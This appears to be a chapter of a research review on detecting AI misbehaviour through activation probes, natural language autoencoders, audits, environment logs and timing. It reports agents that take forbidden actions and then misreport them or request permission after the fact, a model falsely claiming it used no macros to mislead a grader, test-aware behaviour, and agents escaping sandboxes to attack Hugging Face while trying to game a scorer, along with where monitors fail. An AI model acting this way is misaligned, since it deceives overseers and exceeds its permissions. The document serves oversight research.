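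Ivanova and colleagues set difficult tasks for methods that read a model's reasoning. Across seven of them, word-frequency classifiers and one kind of probe both scored well above chance, and trained methods did slightly better than language models on average. In Chan and colleagues' study, by contrast, a probe clearly beat a text classifier trained on labels, but that classifier was a large language model fine-tuned on the text, and they did not test simple word frequencies.

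The text monitors in Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests were instruction-following language models with no training on FIBS. A text classifier trained on the 163,016 FIBS transcripts would be a fairer comparison, especially if it could also read the system prompt and the follow-up question. It might close the small gap in AUROC on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, but no amount of training could help it distinguish the two models' identical denials.

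## Translating activations into sentences

A probe tests for one thing that researchers chose in advance, such as whether a statement is false, but an overseer often doesn't know what to look for. In the invented run, a probe might flag "All tests pass" as a lie, but its score wouldn't show whether the agent's activations also represented a deadline, an impatient user or how someone would grade the work. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary prose.

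### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the best-known tool of this kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. In an NLA, the compressed version is English text. The method uses three copies of one language model:

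1. Researchers run text through the first copy, the target model, and save its activations at one token and one layer. This gives a vector *h*. The target itself never changes.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* at a place in its prompt where it would normally receive a word. It writes four or five short passages describing the vector.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only that description and produces a new vector, *ĥ*.
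4. A computer measures the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, with activations scaled to a length of 1.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser, by making it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to close reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

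FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from *ĥ* to *h*) / (average squared distance from the mean activation to *h*)

If guessing the mean activation every time gave an average squared distance of 0.5, and the NLA gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give an FVE of 1.

The two models could score well on this measure by inventing a code that people can't read. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be processing at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Some early runs that skipped the training on summaries produced garbled text even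 as their FVE improved.

One experiment shows that the descriptions can capture something the model uses. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations, a technique called steering. About half the time, the model's second line ended in "mouse" or "house".

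An activation oracle is a related tool that takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and writes an answer. Researchers train it on activations for which they know the answers, often because an instruction in the prompt determined them. An overseer can ask an oracle about a specific concern, but the question may prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names.

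According to Denamganaï, other researchers' oracles have recovered secrets that a model learned in training but never mentioned in its conversations. Someone reading only the transcripts could not have found them.

### Why the training does not reward truth

The training rewards a description for helping to rebuild a vector. True descriptions often help, so the training indirectly favors them to some extent. But it never checks a description against the facts or compares it with a false alternative, so a false detail can remain if it makes little difference to the reconstruction.

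Denamganaï measured how little a false claim in the description can change the reconstruction, using a publicly released NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. In one conversation, the description included the claim that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" made that claim false and left the rest of the description unchanged. The table gives the average angle between the true activation and the reconstruction for edits of this kind, and the squared distance each angle implies.

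| Description given to the reconstructor | Angle | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0° | 0.146 |
| One claim made false | 22.1° | 0.146 |
| Same claims, lightly reworded | 23.8° | 0.170 |
| Description of another conversation | 45.9° | 0.607 |

Lightly rewording the text while keeping every claim did more damage than making a claim false. Training therefore strongly pushes the verbaliser to describe the right conversation but does little to make it get the details right.

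Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model pick out claims in their NLAs' descriptions that could be checked against the original text. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that was not in the text. Descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

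Denamganaï describes an even more worrying experiment by Zhang and Turner, who first trained one NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions. It ended training with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started normally. A language model judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 7.6% of the second's. The second had started at 21%, so reinforcement learning made its claims less plausible while improving its reconstructions. These figures come from a small model and an untested judge, but they show that a good FVE is little reason to believe a description.

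Denamganaï's main experiment tested whether a monitor could use an NLA to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. In place of a human monitor, it used the reconstructor to turn each candidate account into a vector, then chose the account whose vector was closer to the real activation. This method chose the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent account with one false claim, it chose the true account only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

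This second result comes from 35 conversations and a single released model, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's original descriptions were true, so some of the claims may have been false before they were altered. Measuring distance may also discard information in the reconstructor's output. A trained classifier scored 0.903 at separating original descriptions from superficially altered ones, compared with 0.533 for distance, but Denamganaï has not tried it on the false rivals.

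The experiment also covered only claims that can be checked against the transcript, such as whether the user had asked about trademarks or about copyright. These are the easiest claims to check, yet the training signal barely distinguished true ones from false ones. The experiment didn't test claims about a model's plans and intentions, so NLAs may do better or worse on those.

The verbaliser's descriptions appear to carry their ordinary meaning rather than a private code shared with the reconstructor, though they may still be wrong. When another model reworded descriptions without changing their meaning, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing descriptions, or translating them into French, reduced the FVE only slightly.

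### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested, so a transcript of good behaviour can give false reassurance. Overseers can spot this if the model writes down its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and researchers watch for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's description of the model's activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

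To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model check their descriptions for signs of test awareness. They flagged a transcript if the model found such signs in at least one description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97% of them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports how often the NLA detected signs that the model was aware of being tested. On a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, the rate was 16% of transcripts, although the model never mentioned a test in any of them. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations with users who had allowed training on their data.

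Nobody can observe directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three indirect checks:

- **Tests against real use.** On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. As a comparison, it flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own staff using a coding assistant. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.
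- **Steering.** On six evaluations, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a state associated with being tested. The share of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

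The researchers conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that a model does not express, but much of the evidence also fits another explanation. The verbaliser is a copy of a model that has learned what SWE-bench problems look like, so it might mention the benchmark when an activation represents only a certain kind of bug report. The verbaliser would then have recognised the test even if the target had not. More realistic prompts would also make the verbaliser less likely to guess that the problem came from the benchmark. Steering is stronger evidence because it changes the activations directly, but the verbaliser might only be describing what the researchers added.

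Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than an activation contains. They think the risk is smaller than with a follow-up question such as "Was that a test?", because the verbaliser sees only one activation, while a model answering the question can reconsider the whole transcript. They add that a deceptive model might answer dishonestly. But other evidence makes the risk hard to dismiss. According to Denamganaï, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that the descriptions such tools produce often reflect the tools' own knowledge rather than the target model's.

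The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed anything. They also depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged with 50 descriptions each, and about 10% with 100.

The NLA also missed suspicions that the model had written down. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a monitor that read the text. The 50 tokens were a small sample of responses thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion showed no sign of it. An overseer who replaced the transcript with NLA descriptions would therefore lose evidence that the transcript contained.

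### Audits with and without the tools

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs could help an AI auditor find a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in recipes and had dozens of other odd habits. Researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of those biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models.

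Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to suggest chocolate, read the descriptions of its activations and found one in which the behaviour was identified as a known reward-model bias. The researchers had trained the NLA on generic text that did not include the invented study, but its starting weights came from the target model, so it had some access to what the target had learned.

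This is good evidence that a description can reveal something a reader would struggle to find in the text, but the auditors failed at least 85% of the time. They also had help that a real auditor might lack, because earlier research had shown which layer of this model represented reward-model bias, and the researchers trained the NLA there. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connected them. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued.

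When auditors could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. The NLA improved results when auditors had the full training data, because they then tended to search the later stages, which did not contain the study.

*AuditBench* tested more models and got less favourable results with white-box tools. It planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

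| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools needed no access to activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With simulated user messages, it writes what a user might say next. With prefilling, it finishes a reply whose beginning has been written for it. These tools helped when a second model generated many varied prompts, but not when the agent had to write each prompt itself. The gains were largest for models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it.

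White-box tools helped with the easier models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across five white-box tools. The rate barely changed for models trained on example conversations. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools, beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. *AuditBench* appeared three months before Anthropic's NLA paper and did not test NLAs.

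Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them in isolation but did not help the agent find the answer. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate useful output from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Output written in sentences is easier to read, but that doesn't remove these problems, particularly if many of the sentences are false. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

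*AuditBench* mostly compared examining a model's internals with questioning the model more thoroughly. An overseer with only a finished transcript can do neither, so the results are not evidence that the original transcript was enough. They do give auditors a reason to try many prompts before turning to activations, and they suggest that better questioning may account for what looks like insight into a model's internals.

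The two sets of results may also differ because the auditors were looking for different things. Many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* show up in a model's answers when it is asked the right question. In Anthropic's game, the auditor had to find the idea behind the behaviour. NLAs helped with that but did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. If this pattern holds for other models, descriptions of activations will be more useful for explaining behaviour than for discovering it.

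### What an uncheckable description is worth

Suppose an NLA describes the activations at "All tests pass" as "concealing the skipped test from the grader". The overseer can confirm from the transcript that the agent skipped a test, but not that it meant to conceal this. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often this description appears when the agent is concealing the skipped test than when it has forgotten it. If the description appeared in 60% of deliberate cases and 30% of forgetful ones, it would only double the odds of concealment. If it appeared in just 5% of forgetful ones, it would multiply the odds by 12. Researchers can estimate such rates for claims about the text, which they can check, but for claims about intentions they would first need cases where they knew what the model intended.

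A fluent description is no substitute for those rates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before trusting them. Recurring themes are less likely to be random errors, but they could still come from a mistake the verbaliser makes every time, such as assuming that anyone who skips a test is hiding the fact.

The most convincing cases are those where a description led researchers to something they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the model began its reply. In one prompt, they mentioned it even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The researchers suspected that the training data paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language, and they later found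 such data.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A careful reader could see from the transcript that the model had ignored the calculator. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers used a separate method to trace which internal features influenced the answer, and the results supported this explanation. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

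Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The script itself showed that the statement was false. The NLA's description added a possible motive, which was to mislead a program that would grade the work. An overseer could reasonably investigate the grading system based on that description, but would need more evidence before reporting the motive as fact.

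A description that mentions nothing suspicious is even weaker evidence. The NLA reads one layer, and the relevant information may be in another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which limits how much of a run an overseer can examine. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts.

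Researchers disagree about how much safety work can rely on examining models' internals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with dangerous failures that behavioural tests handle badly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team did so partly because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, which Lindsey thinks makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

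Anthropic has used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but considers them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

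## Tool traces, behaviour logs and timing

An agent's actions are easier to establish than its intentions, because the computers that carry out the actions keep their own records of them. Nobody can check a description of the agent's intentions against the intentions themselves.

### Three records of one action

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent runs a script called "cleanup" and reports that it has finished. An overseer could consult three records of this, shown here with invented contents:

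| Record | Who writes it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The model | "I removed some temporary files." |
| The tool call in the transcript | The model writes the request, and the scaffold adds the result | "run cleanup", then "done" |
| The environment log | The operating system | 312 deleted files, 12 of them from a backup folder |

An agent's report of its actions can be wrong even if nothing in the transcript contradicts it. A tool call shows what the agent requested, but one short request can start other programs whose actions never reach the transcript. The system may also refuse a request or carry out only part of it. In such cases the environment log adds a lot of information about what happened.

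Environment logs also have gaps, because they cover only the machines and events that an engineer chose to record. If an agent fills in a form on someone else's website, the site's owner may have the best record of the result. A log also rarely shows whether the agent had permission. Deleting a backup produces the same entry whether or not the owner agreed to it, so an overseer has to read the log alongside the agent's instructions.

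### The same action with and without permission

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) compared text and activations from the same agent runs and used the environment log to establish what had happened. Their test, CAPE-Bench, uses simulated tools and has 24 task templates on subjects such as data exports, access rights and backups. Each template has two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy, a message from an owner or the status of a ticket. That fact permits a critical action in one version but not in the other.

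The matched versions prevent a monitor from scoring well just by recognising a risky kind of action. A monitor that flagged every data export, for example, would raise an alarm in both versions. The matching also provides a check on the experiment. The two versions look the same until the agent reads the deciding fact, so no monitor should be able to tell them apart before then. The monitors' AUROCs at that stage were between 0.48 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

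Fayyazi and colleagues ran four open-weight models through more than 200,000 episodes. In the main test, agents that had read the deciding fact then took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model. A language model compared each agent's final report with the environment log. After these violations, it judged 5% of reports from Gemma-4 to be false, 7% from gpt-oss, 46% from Qwen3.8 and 71% from Muse. About nine in ten of the reports it called false really were.

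Some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as though they had not yet taken it. When the approver refused, the agent could report that it had been unable to complete the action, even though it had succeeded. Fayyazi and colleagues call this retroactive permission laundering. Across 1,081 violations by three of the models, 70% of reports were false when the agent had asked for permission afterwards, compared with 8% when it had not.

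That contrast overstates the late request as a warning sign, because the models differ so much. Muse asked for permission afterwards in 43% of its violations, but it lied in about 70% of them whether it asked or not. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss rarely asked afterwards, and when they did, a false report was 11 to 23 times more likely. After adjusting for the model and the task, the researchers found that a late request made a false report 2.8 times as likely, compared with nearly nine times in the raw percentages.

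An approver who sees only the request has no reason to be suspicious, and a user who reads only the report would think the agent had respected a refusal. Fayyazi and colleagues write that only the environment log shows the truth. But the agent's context also contained the successful action, so the false report is a contextual falsehood, and someone who read the whole transcript could have caught it. The log adds a record of the order of events that does not depend on the agent's account.

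Forgetfulness explains few of these false reports. When the researchers inserted the true activity log just before the agent wrote its report, the share of false reports after a late request fell only from 80% to 71%.

Older commercial models tended to lie before the action instead. Fayyazi and colleagues examined 894 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini made to customers' records in a customer-service test called τ²-bench. In 26% of the 227 changes that broke the rules, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It never did so before the 667 permitted changes. An overseer could expose such a lie by checking the booking record.

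### Predicting violations and false reports

Fayyazi and colleagues also tested whether activations could predict that an agent was about to break a rule or lie about it. They trained linear probes on the activations and compared them with two text monitors: a classifier trained on the words in everything the agent had read and written, and a language model that read the history and the agent's reasoning but had no training on these tasks. The table gives AUROCs, calculated within each model and task template so that a monitor couldn't score higher by recognising the task.

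| What the monitor had to predict | Probe | Trained text classifier | Untrained reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later violation, just after the agent read the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| A violation, just before the action | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| A violation, compared only with the same action when permitted | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| A false report, with no pressure on the agent | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
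| A false report, when told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

The probe did slightly better immediately after the agent read the deciding fact, but no method predicted violations well at that point. By the time the agent had written its plan, the probe's AUROC was 0.94, and monitoring the text worked just as well. When the harmless cases were all permitted versions of the same action, both text monitors beat the probe, as one might expect when the permission is written in the text.

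The best result for activations came when researchers told agents that their reasoning was monitored and that they should keep any discussion of permissions out of it. In the planned test, the probe scored 0.81 at predicting false reports and the reasoning monitor scored 0.65. In a later analysis of three of the models, an improved set of probes scored 0.88 and the monitor again scored 0.65. That analysis included only 32 false reports, and the researchers had not specified it in advance.

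The text monitor scored 0.65 both with and without the pressure, so these figures don't show that hiding the reasoning made it less effective. The gap between the monitor and the probe widened because the probe did better under pressure, for reasons that are unclear. The trained text classifier scored only slightly below the probe, at 0.78 in the planned test and 0.79 in the later one. It could still use the agent's actions and messages, which the instruction to hide permissions did not remove. The activation probe therefore clearly outperformed the untrained monitor that read the reasoning, but its advantage over the trained classifier that read the whole text was small and uncertain.

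The researchers then used the probe to prevent violations. They restarted episodes from just before an agent had taken a forbidden action. If the probe raised an alarm, the system steered the model's activations and had the model rewrite that step. With Gemma-4, this cut violations at that step from 41% to 5.5%. But when the episodes continued for six more turns, 70% of the prevented violations happened anyway.

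Checking every action worked better. In the most successful version, the system steered the agent at the first alarm and asked an approver about the proposed action at each later alarm. The share of episodes with violations fell from 70% to 9% with Gemma-4, from 41% to 7% with Qwen3.8, from 35% to 20% with Muse and from 78% to 60% with gpt-oss. The agents still completed about as much permitted work as before. The system itself sent the request before the action ran, so an agent could not present a finished action as a pending one.

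A reasoning monitor could have blocked about as many violations as the probe at the moment of decision, but each check took 33 seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the probe.

The probe responds to whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised. In another test, AgentDojo, attackers planted instructions that appeared to come from the user. The agents believed the instructions were genuine, so the original probe did not flag their actions, and the researchers had to retrain it on 29 of the new tasks. A reliable record of what the user requested would expose the forgery regardless of what the agent believed.

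CAPE-Bench can't show how useful environment logs would be in practice. Its simulated environment recorded every relevant action correctly, and the researchers treated that record as the truth. Real logs are incomplete, and someone has to find the important entries. The study also didn't include agents trained to evade the probe.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them apart and off the internet. Agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and later to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents used the shared store to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems between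 July 11 and July 13.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, is unusually informative about evidence because the investigators could compare many records of the same events. Both companies also had security records.

| Record | Size or date | What it was most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with full reasoning | About 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long | What individual agents did and why |
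| Message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | How agents worked together |
| OpenAI's security alerts | June 27, July 5 and July 19 | Unusual activity on its own systems |
| Hugging Face's action log | More than 17,000 events | What the attackers did inside Hugging Face |

The transcripts were the best evidence of motive. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in learning about or accessing the scorer. Hugging Face's log showed an intruder searching its systems, but it did not show that the intruder was trying to pass a test.

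Logs can still offer some evidence about intentions. Fortune (2026) reports that whenever the attackers sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they asked it only to simulate the action. That suggests they were exploring what they could do, not trying to cause damage.

Some agents volunteered to disable the program they had to exploit, which made them almost certain to fail their own tasks. This would have been puzzling in a single transcript, but the message board showed that other agents had asked them to do it as an experiment that might help the group. One agent coordinated much of the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

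METR also used the message board to find out how much activity was missing from the transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity. Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, often because its software container had restarted. Someone with only the transcripts would have had no comparable way to measure what was missing.

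METR found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

### Alerts that came too early or too late

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On June 27, a security tool detected unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff decided the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after the store had failed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time that the agents had been communicating.

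Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, explains that a language model was sorting through the company's security data, and that several signals taken together revealed the intrusion. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI learned that its own agents were involved only after another alert on July 19. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store. Identifying the attacker required matching the two companies' records, since neither set was enough alone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*,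 notes that the identification came about a week after the breach.

At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents and focused less on research tests like this one. It says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible, because the agents were often open about what they were doing. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and its report doesn't give a false positive rate. An earlier alert also might not have stopped the attack, since staff had investigated the June alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

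Catching the misbehaviour may not have required reading the reasoning. OpenAI also has a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. The incident is therefore poor evidence that transcripts hide serious misbehaviour. Most of the transcripts contained plain evidence of it, but no monitor or person was reading them in time.

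Reading the transcripts afterwards was also a large job. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days of work at OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

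### Patterns across many runs

Comparing many runs can show whether a behaviour is becoming more common or occurs mainly on certain tasks. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack and found that its agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, increased sharply.

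Comparing runs also suggested a cause. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Removing impossible tasks might therefore prevent more of this behaviour than punishing individual agents.

A hypothetical coding agent switched off a failing test in 30 of 200 runs. If harmless slips caused this in 1% of runs, an overseer would expect only about two cases. The overseer would still need to read some of the 30 transcripts, since a fault in the testing software could produce the same count.

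Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If an agent does something harmful in one run in 1,000, an overseer who examines 200 runs has only an 18% chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. These figures come from 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of runs, and assume that the runs are independent and the overseer recognises the behaviour.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not independent. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack joined the attack, because they had read about the same opportunity. An overseer who tested each agent alone would have learned little about how they would behave together.

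Patterns can matter within a single log as well. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to Fortune. A reviewer who looked at each action separately would have seen mostly errors, but together the actions gradually revealed a route into Hugging Face's systems.

### A false tip that went unnoticed

A record doesn't help if nobody looks at it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

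Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which cites other news reports. The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The model had sent the tip 81 days earlier. The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources.

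If the model submitted the form through an ordinary tool call, its transcript and a log of web traffic would both have shown the action on the day it happened. An overseer wouldn't have needed the model's activations to see that it had sent information about a murder to the police. The hard part was noticing one bad action among many harmless ones.

Automatic monitors find only what their designers built them to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also scanned the transcripts of recent tests for sandbox escapes and for sandboxes that engineers had set up wrongly. Neither kind of monitor would necessarily catch a false tip from a model whose task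 already involved using real websites. A simple rule that held back every form addressed to a police or government website might catch one, but it would also block some harmless submissions.

### Timing in people

Lying slows people down in computerised tests. In *Lying takes time*, Suchotzki and colleagues (2017) combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found a large difference between response times for lies and truths (*d* = 1.05), even after correcting for publication bias. A common explanation is that a liar has to hold back the true answer and produce another one, which takes extra mental effort.

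Response time was almost useless as a cue to lying in the studies Levine lists, but the computerised tests are much more controlled. Participants usually answer short questions by pressing a key as quickly as they can, and researchers average the times from many answers. In a conversation, someone may have prepared a lie, or may pause before a true answer because the question is difficult or upsetting.

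People can also weaken the test on purpose. Suchotzki and colleagues found that the difference was smaller, but still large, when participants were told to avoid detection. Their separate analysis of 17 studies found that countermeasures could weaken the test. A person could, for example, pause before true answers as well as false ones.

### Timing in models

A language model's delay comes mostly from waiting for a free server, processing the prompt, and producing the answer one token at a time. If the wait is 0.4 seconds, processing the prompt takes 0.6 seconds, and the model writes 200 tokens at 0.02 seconds each, the whole answer takes 5 seconds. If a busy server doubles the time for each token, the same answer takes 9 seconds. If the model first writes 300 tokens of reasoning at the original speed, the total is 11 seconds.

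In a standard transformer, every token passes through the same stack of layers, so a one-word lie takes about as long to generate as a one-word truth. A model may write more reasoning before it lies, but the token count measures this more accurately than response time does. Timing could still help a customer who can't see the reasoning or the token count, because a long delay before a short answer suggests that the model wrote something first, though a busy server could also cause the delay.

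Some methods for running models faster make the time per token vary. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once. Predictable text arrives faster than surprising text. A predictable lie would also arrive quickly, so speed is evidence of how well the small model predicted the words, not of whether they are true.

Timing could become more informative if models spent different amounts of computation on different tokens. A model that loops through the same layers, as GPT-6 Astra does, could in principle use more loops for difficult tokens. A sudden increase in loops might show where the model was doing work that it did not write down. An operator would do better to record the number of loops than to infer it from a delay. The number would still not be a reliable sign of deception, because an honest answer to a hard arithmetic problem might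 need more loops than a lie that the model had learned in training.

Timing is already useful for checking claims about work outside the model, as with the 8-second test run in the invented example. If an agent claims to have run a two-hour experiment but the log shows that the program started ten minutes ago, the claim is false. A long duration is much weaker evidence that the work was done, because a program can run for two hours without doing anything useful.

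Timestamps also show the order of events. In the CAPE-Bench episodes, a request for permission looked normal until someone compared its timestamp with that of the action. This comparison requires records from both the approval system and the machine that ran the action, with clocks that agree closely enough to show whether the request or the action came first.

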